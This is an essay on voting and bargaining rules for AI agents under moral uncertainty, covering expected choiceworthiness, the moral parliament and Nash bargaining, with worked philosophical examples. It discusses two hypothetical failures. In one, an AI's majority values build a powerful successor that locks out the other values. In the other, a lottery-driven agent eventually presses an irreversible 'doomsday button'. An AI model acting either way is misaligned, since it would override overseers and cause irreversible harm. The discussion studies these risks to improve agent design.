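# The moral parliament and voting rules for AI agents under moral uncertainty

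## Moral uncertainty and maximising expected choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which ethical theory is correct. It differs from empirical uncertainty because a person may know exactly what each available act would bring about and still not know which act is right. Philosophers have proposed several ways to act under moral uncertainty, including following the theory that seems most likely, averaging over the theories, and imagining a parliament in which delegates representing the theories bargain or vote. The designer of an artificial agent must also choose a rule, because the agent has to act before ethicists have settled their disagreements.

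In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent at a switch can divert it onto a side track, where it will hit one person instead. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents in small simulated versions of this scene, using simplified forms of two theories. Utilitarianism counts all harms, whatever their cause, so diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. Deontology, a family of theories that judge acts by rules, here counts only the harms that the agent causes, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. The theories disagree about what to do even though the outcome of each choice is certain, so an agent that is unsure between them needs a further rule for choosing.

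Maximising expected choiceworthiness requires two quantities. Credence is the probability that an agent, or its designer, gives to a theory, and an agent's credences sum to one. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, written as a number on that theory's own scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, classify theories by how much information these numbers carry. An ordinal theory only ranks the options, so any other numbers in the same order would represent it equally well. An interval-scale theory also fixes the relative size of the gaps between options. Suppose a trolley could go down one of three tracks, killing one, two or five people. Utilitarianism would score the tracks −1, −2 and −5, so the gap between two deaths and five would be three times the gap between one death and two.

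The numbers of an interval-scale theory are still partly a matter of convention. Multiplying the three scores by 10 and adding 7 gives −3, −13 and −43. The gaps are now 10 and 30, in the same ratio as before. This is a positive affine rescaling, which replaces W with kW + c, where k is greater than zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The new numbers represent the same preferences, so an agent that followed utilitarianism alone would behave identically with either set. The choice of k matters a great deal when the agent has to combine two theories.

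AI designers have a practical reason to take moral uncertainty into account. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A designer who writes one moral theory into the reward commits the agent to that theory, even where its verdicts look extreme. Ecoffet and Lehman present moral uncertainty as a way to curb such behaviour. There is also reason to distrust a designer who feels sure of a theory. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychologists' finding that people who call themselves 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and there is little reason to expect them to do better in ethics.

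Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect conduct at all. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, not on that person's beliefs about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the example of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare most likely has no moral value, but finds the opposite view plausible too. Since the risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, they argue that there is surely some sense in which she would be making a mistake if she ordered the foie gras. Externalism is also of little help to an engineer, because nobody knows how to program an agent to follow whichever moral theory is true.

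### My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to choose an option permitted by the theory with the highest credence. It is easy to apply and never requires comparing one theory's choiceworthiness scores with another's. A related rule, My Favourite Option, adds up the credences of all the theories that permit each option and selects the option most likely to be permissible.

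*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a case in which the two rules give different answers. Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. The pie would please her most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Three are forms of utilitarianism that count, respectively, the welfare of humans only, of all vertebrates, including pigs, and of all animals, including clams. The fourth is a rule against eating pork.

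| Option | Humans only (40%) | Vertebrates (30%) | All animals (10%) | No pork (20%) | Credence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

My Favourite Theory picks the pork pie, although Kira is 60% sure that eating it is wrong. My Favourite Option picks the linguine.

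My Favourite Theory has a deeper problem, which is that its verdict depends on how one counts theories. In another example from Newberry and Ord, an agent has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, the theory that each person should pursue their own interests. Utilitarianism comes in many slightly different versions. If the agent spreads its 90% evenly over ten of them, each has 9%, and egoism becomes the favourite even though the agent's moral outlook hasn't changed. The agent may then have to do something it is 90% sure is wrong instead of something it is 90% sure is right.

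Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a version of the rule in 2014, count two theories as one if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which their prescriptions differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that this leaves any realistic agent with only a tiny credence in its favourite theory. Their example is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. How much more is disputed, so the view has many variants. An agent with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 prioritarian variants would have to follow utilitarianism even where all 98 variants opposed it. Gustafsson abandoned the rule in 2022 for a different reason, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Over a series of choices, the rule can recommend a sequence that is worse in expectation than some available alternative according to every theory in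 which the agent has any credence.

My Favourite Option avoids the problem of counting theories, because the ten versions of utilitarianism combine their 90% credence wherever they agree. But it has a similar problem with counting options, and its pairwise choices can form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two theories then rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. An agent that faces these options two at a time could keep swapping and end up with an option that is certain to be worse than one it could have had.

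Both rules also ignore how much is at stake. Suppose an act would slightly benefit one person and massively harm some animals, and the agent has 49% credence that those animals have moral standing. The act is probably right, so both rules can endorse it, even though most people would call it reckless.

### Averaging over the theories

Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, takes account of stakes as well as credences. The agent multiplies each theory's score for an option by its credence in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total:

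EC(A) = C₁W₁(A) + C₂W₂(A) + … + CₙWₙ(A)

Here A is an option, Cᵢ the credence in theory i, and Wᵢ(A) the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. Ecoffet and Lehman write the same sum as a reward, R(s, a, s′) = Σ CᵢWᵢ(s, a, s′), for an agent that takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this reward without modification, which makes the approach attractive to people building such agents.

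MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with a medical case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, while splitting it equally would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare.

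| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial wins by a clear margin, even though Susan is certain that it is not the best option. Neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option can select it, because both choose only among options that some theory ranks first.

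When two theories disagree about two options, MEC compares the ratio of their credences with the ratio of their stakes. At credences of 90% and 10%, MEC favours the option ranked higher under the less credible theory if the gap between the options is more than nine times as large on that theory's scale. In Kira's case, this probably favours the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord point out that only a little of her own pleasure is at stake if human welfare alone counts, whereas on the other views the stakes are the slaughter of an animal or the breach of an absolute rule.

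The main positive argument for MEC is an analogy with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under empirical uncertainty. That theory weighs each possible outcome by its probability, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to use a different method when the uncertainty is moral. The method works well for mathematical truths, which are necessary and, unlike coin tosses, have no chances, so the same features in moral truths would not be a reason to reject it. For example, someone who has not computed the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a 7.

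In another of their cases, a woman called Sophie is sure that eating a person is wrong but does not know whether a chicken is a person in the relevant sense. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what personhood requires. If the two kinds of uncertainty required different decision rules, Sophie might have to work hard to classify her doubt before deciding whether to eat chicken.

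Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, question the analogy with gambling. They observe that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while rival moral theories have no obvious common currency. They also doubt that a morally uncertain person needs a rule for finding the best gamble, and would rather look for the best compromise. They do not regard either point as fatal to MEC. The second seems as much a statement of a different aim as an objection, and the first is more serious.

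### The choice of units

Kaczmarek and colleagues work through a case that they call Torn Up. Jane is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar spent on deworming pills for distant children is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is the other way round. Let d be the percentage of her money that goes to deworming, so that 100 − d goes to soup kitchens. The scores are then:

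- on the pro-deworming theory, 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d;
- on the pro-soup-kitchen theory, d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d.

Expected choiceworthiness is 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d. This rises with every extra dollar for deworming, so Jane should give all $100 to deworming. The total is then 340, compared with 308 for a 60–40 split matching her credences and 260 if everything goes to soup kitchens. Under MEC, the 60–40 split that many people find natural is optimal only by coincidence, for instance when all the options tie.

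Doubling the pro-soup-kitchen theory's scores gives 1,000 − 8d. This is a positive affine rescaling, so the theory still holds that a dollar for soup kitchens is worth five for deworming. But expected choiceworthiness becomes 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(1,000 − 8d) = 460 − 0.8d. The slope is now negative instead of positive, so every dollar should go to soup kitchens. The recommendation flips at a factor of 1.5, where all divisions of the money tie at 360. Only the choice of units has changed, since Jane's credences and both theories' views of every possible donation are the same as before.

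MEC therefore needs an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how a unit of choiceworthiness in one theory compares with a unit in another. Only the size of the unit matters, because adding a constant to one theory's scores changes every option's total by the same amount and does not change the ranking. In the trolley case, the comparison determines whether four extra deaths on the utilitarian scale count for more or less than breaking a constraint against killing on the deontological scale. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if one theory's rewards are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory will have undue weight, and that it is not at all clear what conversion would put utilitarianism and deontology on a common scale.

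Sceptics argue that no correct conversion between theories' units exists. The usual way to define gaps in choiceworthiness within a theory is through gambles. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C if, according to the theory, a guarantee of B is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. These gambles fix a theory's numbers only up to a positive affine rescaling. If choiceworthiness is nothing more than a theory's ranking of gambles, it is meaningless to claim that one theory's unit is larger than another's.

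Even a natural-looking conversion can give strange results. The philosopher Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the policy produces a gain of 6 billion units under total utilitarianism, from 6 billion to 12 billion, and a loss of half a unit under average utilitarianism. If the units are equal, an agent following MEC must be more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view to reject the policy.

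MacAskill and colleagues first reply that the sceptical argument would rule out too many comparisons between theories. For example, a utilitarianism that counts only humans agrees with one that counts all sentient creatures on every choice that affects only humans, and it would be odd to deny that saving a human life has the same value on both. Susan's table relies on this assumption. People also compare moral outlooks in ordinary speech, as when someone says that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous.

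We can use intuitions about sacrifice to estimate moral stakes roughly. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that failing to give to the very poor is as bad as letting a child drown. Refusing to spend $3,200 to save a drowning child would clearly be wrong, and it still seems wrong if the money buys only a one-in-ten chance of a rescue. At one in a hundred, the intuition becomes shaky. So if Singer is right, the stakes of giving $3,200 to an effective charity are at least ten times, and perhaps less than a hundred times, what they are if he is wrong. On those figures, a person with 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and a person with less than 1% may keep the money.

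These examples show that some comparisons make sense, but they give less support for comparing theories with little in common. One proposal is to set two theories' units by a choice on which they agree, but the resulting exchange rate may not hold for other choices. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a prioritarian who values each life at the square root of its length. Suppose two people aged 16 would each live nine more years if rescued. Both theories hold that rescuing the second adds as much value as rescuing the first, which is 9 units for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. For two people aged 64, each rescue still adds 9 units for the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.5, for the prioritarian, so the exchange rate nearly doubles.

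They answer that all theories place options on a single universal scale of choiceworthiness. On this account, "prioritarianism" names a class of theories that share a structure but differ in how much is at stake according to each, and an agent should spread its credence across them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the obvious worry that rival theories may not share a scale.

Suppose they do, and Jane divides her 40% evenly between the original pro-soup-kitchen theory and the version with doubled units. Expected choiceworthiness is then 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.2(500 − 4d) + 0.2(1,000 − 8d), which is 360 whatever the value of d. If she favours either version even slightly, maximising expected choiceworthiness requires giving the whole fortune to one charity. The calculation now has a definite answer for any credences she chooses, but she has to decide how to divide her credence between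 the versions instead of which units to use, and she may have no better idea how to do that. For theories that can't be compared at all, MacAskill and colleagues fall back on rules that normalise each theory's scores or use only its ranking of the options.

### Fanaticism

Even if the units were agreed, MEC would still be open to fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence dominates a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. Doug has 99% credence in utilitarianism, under which saving the lives adds 10 and the lie subtracts 0.01, so lying is better by 9.99. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory under which lying is wrong whatever the consequences.

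If absolutism puts lying N units behind telling the truth, the expected advantage of lying is 0.99 × 9.99 − 0.01 × N, or about 9.89 − 0.01N, which turns negative once N passes 989. Even if the credence in absolutism is only one in a million, the advantage still turns negative once N exceeds about 10 million. An absolute prohibition seems to require an infinite N, and then any credence above zero is enough to stop Doug from lying.

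Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a religious counterpart, in which a donor is almost certain that malaria nets are the best use of a gift but has a tiny credence in a religion according to which saving one soul is worth astronomically more than saving one life.

One defence is to accept the result, and another is to say that a reasonable agent has zero or only infinitesimal credence in theories of this kind. MacAskill and colleagues reject both. If an agent had zero credence in such a theory, no evidence could make it plausible. Zero credence would therefore require a great deal of confidence that Kant was wrong. Accepting the result fails because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, and some in theories on which either act is infinitely right. The expected choiceworthiness of each option is then undefined, so MEC recommends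 nothing.

Their main reply is that decisions under empirical uncertainty face the same problem. A person should not give zero credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, and expected utility theory has no fully satisfactory way to handle that possibility either. They argue that whatever solves the problem for empirical uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. This is a fair reply to critics who regard fanaticism as a special defect of MEC, but it is little help to a designer who needs the agent to behave sensibly before decision theorists find the solution. The standard fix, which sets upper and lower limits on the scores, produces bizarre recommendations of its own when an agent gets close to a limit.

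One reply to the worry that an absolutist theory will swamp the others is specific to moral theories. An absolutist theory may be merely ordinal, ranking every lie below every honest act without any fact about how far below. A rule that used only this ranking would then prevent the swamping.

The calculation so far assumed that utilitarianism and absolutism agree about the value of a life. Suppose instead that they agree about the wrongness of a lie. Saving ten lives is then a thousand times as good as the lie is bad, and the utilitarian numbers are as enormous as the absolutist ones. If Doug gives this version of utilitarianism even a little credence, lying can maximise expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues give the credence required as one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, which fits a lie with a disvalue of 0.1; at 0.01, the fraction is one in 999. This approach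 produces the sensible verdict, but it does so by setting a second theory with gigantic stakes against the first. The decision therefore depends on the ratio between two small credences, and Doug's near-certainty that the ordinary utilitarian sum is correct has no influence on it.

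## The moral parliament: seats, negotiation and the ballot

Under MEC, a theory gains influence by assigning larger numbers to options, so the rule needs a conversion between theories' units and is open to fanaticism. In the moral parliament, the agent instead imagines an assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent follows their decision. A theory with 10% credence has 10% of the seats, whether it treats a decision as trivial or as infinitely important.

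The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom's blog post *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?* (2009) briefly describes the model as "a kind of metaphor" that seemed roughly right. In its example, a person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most issues in return for support on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

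Bostrom acknowledged in a later comment that the model had no rule for setting the agenda and did not fully specify which bargaining tactics to forbid, though blackmail would be one. In 2014, members of the online forum LessWrong tried to fill these gaps in a thread called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. They followed the example of the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on a problem together through many small public comments. One contributor proposed a simple version with 100 delegates, ten bills and full knowledge of everyone's preferences. The contributors did not settle on a formal model, but they found several problems.

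One objection was that delegates might act strategically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worried that they could threaten to vote against something important unless the others made concessions. Another contributor expected rational delegates to exaggerate their preferences to get better terms, and a reply proposed a rule that they cannot. There is a good case for this rule, since a person who misstated a theory's ranking of the options would only be deceiving herself. *Metanormative Methods*, a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quotes MacAskill's point that theories are not agents and cannot hide their rankings.

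If an AI governed by several value systems is designing a more powerful successor, a majority of delegates could vote for one that represents only their own value systems. According to a contributor to the LessWrong thread, participants in two workshops in Boston could not find a voting rule that reliably prevented this. The parliament could add a special rule for building successors, but it would need to define what counts as building one without leaving loopholes. Before delegates know whom a proposal would exclude, they might agree never to support such proposals, but some might refuse, hoping to lock out their opponents first.

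### Seats, motions and deals

Newberry and Ord turned the metaphor into a procedure, though they say it is not a complete formal specification. The agent first allots seats by credence. If all its credences are whole percentages, a parliament of 100 is enough, but a theory with 0.1% credence needs a parliament of 1,000 to get one delegate.

The agent then sets the motions, which are decisions such as what to eat tonight or what to eat in general, each with a list of options. Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense and suggest convening the parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly well defined. Broad motions leave more room for compromise but are harder to think through, while separate votes on narrow motions can produce cyclic verdicts.

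Before voting, the delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option on each motion.

Since power depends only on the number of seats, no one has to compare choiceworthiness across theories. The procedure also seems to avoid the problem of counting theories that My Favourite Theory faces. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same voting power as nine delegates from each of ten versions of utilitarianism, if all ten versions agree about the decision.

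### Proportional chances voting

Under plurality voting, the option with the most votes wins, so delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats can win every motion without offering the other delegates anything. Newberry and Ord instead favour proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option with 51% of the votes then has a 51% chance of winning.

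A small example from Ecoffet and Lehman helps to show how this changes the incentives:

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Theory 2 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

Suppose theory 1 has 60 delegates and theory 2 has 40. If everyone votes for their favourite, C has a 60% chance and A has a 40% chance. This lottery is worth 60 points to theory 1 and 40 to theory 2, each on its own scale. If all the delegates vote for B, each theory gets 99 points, so even the majority gains from the deal. Under plurality voting, theory 1's delegates could get C for certain, so they would have no reason to accept B, which is worth one point less to them.

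Ecoffet and Lehman use the table to criticise a related rule called random dictator, which picks a theory with probability equal to its credence and does whatever that theory ranks first. No theory ranks B first, so random dictator can never select it, a flaw they call No Compromise. Newberry and Ord accept that their ballot is mathematically similar, since one could run it by drawing a single vote from a hat. But their delegates negotiate beforehand, so the vote drawn may be for B.

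Newberry and Ord also argue that some versions of the parliament could choose compromises that MEC misses. Suppose one option is worth 100 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2, another is worth 0 and 100, and a compromise is worth 45 under each. If the two theories' weights add up to one, the compromise scores 45 and the better of the other two options scores at least 50, so MEC cannot choose the compromise, whatever the credences and units.

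But their preferred ballot gives the delegates no reason to do so. If the seats are divided equally, the lottery between the extremes is worth 50 to each side, which is better than the 45 from the compromise. With any other division, the larger side gets even more from the lottery. A dislike of gambling on a terrible outcome shouldn't give the delegates a further reason to prefer the compromise, because a theory's scores are supposed to reflect how it ranks gambles and should already include that dislike.

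If the compromise is worth 55 to each side, both gain from voting for it as long as theory 1 has between 45% and 55% of the seats. MEC recommends it over the same range of credences if the scores are in common units. Doubling theory 2's scores moves MEC's range to between about 62% and 71% credence in theory 1 but does not change the delegates' bargain. In this example, the parliament does not favor compromise more than MEC does, but it has the advantage that its verdict does not depend on units.

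### The doomsday button

Any rule that really uses a lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost every theory rejects. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate the danger with a "doomsday button", which might, for example, shut down the internet forever:

| | Credence | Option A | Option B | Option C | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 39.9% | 0 | 50 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Theory 2 | 60% | 100 | 50 | 25 | −10,000 |
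| Theory 3 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

These figures come from the preprint. The published version has only three options and gives theory 3 a score of zero for all of them, including the button. That looks like a mistake, because the text still describes theory 3 as favouring the button, and the argument works only if it does.

In a single lottery, the agent has a 0.1% chance of pressing the button. But a reinforcement learning agent chooses an action at every time step, and if it holds a lottery each time, its chance of pressing the button at least once in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 50% after 693 steps, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. Ecoffet and Lehman consider holding one lottery over complete policies before the agent is deployed. They doubt that this would work in practice, because many teams would deploy many agents, each with its own lottery. Every later change to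 an agent's credences would also seem to require a new lottery.

Negotiation does not remove the danger in this example. Theory 3's delegates are indifferent between all the other options, so the other delegates have nothing to offer them on this motion. They would have to propose a new option or concede something on another motion.

### An imagined lottery

Newberry and Ord avoid the danger with a device from Bostrom's earlier post. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the agent does whatever gets the most votes. The belief gives the majority a reason to compromise, and the real rule ensures that the button, with one vote in a thousand, is not pressed.

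The device depends on deceiving the delegates. Newberry and Ord admit that real members of parliament would see through the deception over time, but argue that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates do not. This is reasonable in a thought experiment, since nobody is actually deceived and we can work out what people with a false belief would do. The deception is harder to arrange in software. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses an automated parliament that an AI would simulate to decide how to act. If its delegates learned from earlier results, they would soon notice that an option with 40% of the votes never beats one with 60%.

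The deception can also distort the outcome when the delegates believe it. In the button example, theory 2's delegates think they face a 0.1% chance of losing about 10,000 points, an expected loss of about 10, while their ordinary options differ by at most 75. They would therefore make a sizeable concession on some other motion in exchange for the vote of theory 3's single delegate, which could never have won. A ban on blackmail would not prevent this, because the delegate sincerely favours the button.

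Vote splitting is a more serious problem. The LessWrong thread discusses a version of it, and the ten utilitarian theories from the previous section illustrate it. Suppose each utilitarian theory has nine delegates and egoism has ten. Each utilitarian theory gives 100 points to its own favourite charity, 99 to each of the other nine and 0 to selfish spending. The egoists vote for selfish spending.

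The utilitarian delegates believe that selfish spending has a 10% chance of winning however they divide their own votes. Uniting behind one charity would slightly lower the expected score of nine of the ten versions of utilitarianism, from 89.19 to 89.10, so each bloc votes for its own charity. Selfish spending then wins with ten votes to each charity's nine, although theories with 90% of the credence regard it as by far the worst option. An actual lottery would have given it only a 10% chance.

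If the delegates knew that plurality would decide, the utilitarians would unite. But then a majority would have no reason to bargain with a minority, which is the problem the imagined lottery was meant to solve. One contributor to the thread suggested eliminating the weakest option in each of a series of rounds, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds and believe each time that this is the only vote. That would prevent selfish spending here, but it requires stipulating that the delegates are ignorant of more.

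### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord test their parliament on Kira's choice between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would choose the pie under My Favourite Theory and the linguine under My Favourite Option. The parliament has 40 delegates for the humans-only view, 30 for the vertebrates view, 10 for the all-animals view and 20 for the rule against pork.

Newberry and Ord argue that 60 delegates would firmly oppose the pie and 10 would firmly oppose the linguine, while nobody would strongly object to the curry. The opponents would try to negotiate votes away from the first two dishes, so the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, as MEC probably would. This is a judgement, because they say the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

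It is possible to add some structure. Suppose the four views score the dishes as follows, each on its own scale from 0 to 100:

| View | Seats | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 40 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Vertebrates | 30 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| All animals | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| No pork | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The scores are invented, but they fit the story. The curry ranks last under the humans-only view because Kira would enjoy it least, and it ranks just behind the linguine under the vertebrates view for the same reason. The no-pork delegates don't mind whether she eats the curry or the linguine.

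If the no-pork delegates vote for the linguine, it wins with 50 votes to 40 for the pie and 10 for the curry. If they vote for the curry, the pie leads with 40 votes to 30 each for the other dishes. But the no-pork and humans-only delegates could then make a deal in which 15 humans-only delegates switch from the pie, and all 20 no-pork delegates switch from the curry, to the linguine. The humans-only view's expected score would rise from 55 to 57.5, and the supposed chance of eating pork would fall from 40% to 25%. The linguine would win with 65 votes.

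On these figures the parliament picks the linguine. The curry is the worst dish for the largest party, and the vertebrates delegates slightly prefer the linguine, so they have no reason to give it up. The remark that nobody would strongly object to the curry relies on comparing the strength of objections across theories, which the parliament was supposed to make unnecessary. MEC needs the same comparison. With the scores as they stand, it also favours the linguine, which gets 71, against 58.5 for the curry and 40 for the pie. It switches to the curry only if a point on the humans-only scale is worth less than three-eighths of a point on the others.

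The parliament can still choose the curry if other motions are open at the same time. The all-animals delegates could offer to support the vertebrates delegates on another motion in return for their votes for the curry, which the vertebrates delegates like almost as much as the dish they would otherwise back. If the no-pork delegates also voted for it, the curry would have 60 votes. Newberry and Ord's verdict is therefore defensible, but it depends on what else the delegates have to trade.

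This limitation matters most when there is a single decision with two options. In an example from the LessWrong thread, option A is vastly worse than option B under one theory and very slightly better under another. If the second theory is slightly more probable, the parliament chooses A. The delegates have no compromise to propose and no other vote to trade, so the stakes don't affect the result. One contributor suggested adding dummy bills, and admitted that this was an ugly solution. The delegates would have to mistake the dummy bills for real ones, which would add a second deception to the first.

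### Other rules as parliaments

Changing the voting procedure can turn the parliament into any of the rules described so far. Newberry and Ord observe that My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option corresponds to approval voting, in which delegates may vote for every option they find acceptable but may not make deals or vote tactically.

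MEC corresponds to range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. In the case of Susan's drug, the options are giving everything to Anne, splitting the vial and giving everything to Charlotte. Fifty delegates would score these 50, 49 and 0, and the other 50 would score them 50, 98 and 100. The totals are 5,000, 7,350 and 5,000, which are 100 times the expected choiceworthiness of each option. Intertheoretic comparisons become rules about what scores the delegates may give. The rules might require delegates to report honestly on a common scale, or always to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1.

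Rethink Priorities has built software on this principle. Users of its Moral Parliament Tool set their credences in several worldviews and choose a procedure for dividing money between charitable projects. Plurality voting in the tool usually gives the same result as My Favourite Theory. The delegates vote on detailed budgets, so each worldview tends to have a different favourite and the one with the most delegates wins. The same happens with Newberry and Ord's ballot when negotiations fail. The tool's approval voting tends to favour compromise budgets that spread the money around, because by default delegates approve every budget that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one.

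The framework's flexibility is also a weakness. If all these rules are parliaments, an agent cannot act on the advice to follow a moral parliament until somebody chooses a procedure. MEC can borrow from expected utility theory, which is widely accepted, but political theory has no equivalent for a parliament to borrow from. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and impossibility theorems show that every voting method has at least one important theoretical defect. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament completely might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government, though they regard this as a challenge and not a refutation.

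An engineer needs a set of rules whose failures are tolerable and predictable, even if the rules aren't ideal. Proportional chances voting with a secret plurality rule does not yet meet that standard. Its outcome depends on negotiations that nobody has fully specified, and different reasonable guesses about how they work can lead the agent to choose different dinners. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, also finds the model underspecified, and replaces the negotiations and the ballot with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution.

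## Bargaining between theories: the Nash solution and shares of resources

The Nash bargaining solution replaces the delegates' unspecified deals with a calculation. The mathematician John Nash derived the original version in 1950 from four conditions. First, rescaling one party's scores should not change the deal. Second, no other available deal should be better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Third, parties in identical positions should do equally well. Fourth, removing an option the parties would not have chosen should not change the deal. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applied a weighted version of the solution to moral theories.

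In their model, the players are the theories in which the agent has some credence. The options include lotteries, such as a 30% chance of diverting a trolley, and a theory's score for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its scores for the outcomes. The model also needs a disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if the players reach no deal. The agent sets aside every option that some theory ranks below the disagreement point. From the rest, it chooses the option with the largest value of

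(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ is the option's choiceworthiness according to theory i, dᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point according to that theory, and pᵢ is the agent's credence in the theory. Each bracket is one theory's gain from the deal. Because the rule multiplies the gains, it tends to select deals that spread them evenly. Suppose the agent has equal credence in two theories. Gains of 4 and 4 give a product of 4, while gains of 2 and 6 give √12, or about 3.5, although both pairs add up to 8.

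The choice of units does not affect the result, so the change of units that redirected Jane's whole fortune under MEC would make no difference here. Multiplying theory 1's scores by 10 multiplies every option's product by the same number, 10^p₁, so the options stay in the same order. Adding a constant to the theory's scores changes u₁ and d₁ by the same amount, so the constant cancels out.

Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either. If an agent replaces a theory at 90% credence with ten copies at 9%, the product contains ten factors of x^0.09, which multiply to the original x^0.9. The rule also works when the copies differ slightly. In the earlier example, ten utilitarian theories each have 9% credence and a different favourite charity, while egoism has 10%. Selfish spending won under Newberry and Ord's imagined lottery. If the disagreement point gives each theory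 its worst score, the Nash product is largest for a lottery with a 10% chance of selfish spending and a 9% chance for each charity.

### Choosing a disagreement point

In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point might be a strike. Theories do not really bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose to select whichever disagreement point leads to satisfactory verdicts. They consider three main candidates:

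- the worst case, in which each theory gets the lowest score available to it, even if no single option is that bad for every theory;
- random dictator, the credence-weighted lottery over the theories' favourite options;
- an outcome fixed from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing.

The choice of disagreement point matters a great deal in Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley scene, where diverting scores −1 under both theories and doing nothing scores −5 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. If the disagreement point is the worst case for each theory, (−5, −1), then diverting with probability q gives utilitarianism a gain of 4q and deontology a gain of 1 − q. With credence p in utilitarianism, the Nash solution maximizes (4q)^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p), which is largest when q = p. An agent with 70% credence in utilitarianism would therefore divert 70% of the time. The 4 reflects the lives at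 stake, but changing it would not change the best value of q. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the same holds whenever two theories disagree about two options and the disagreement point is the worst case.

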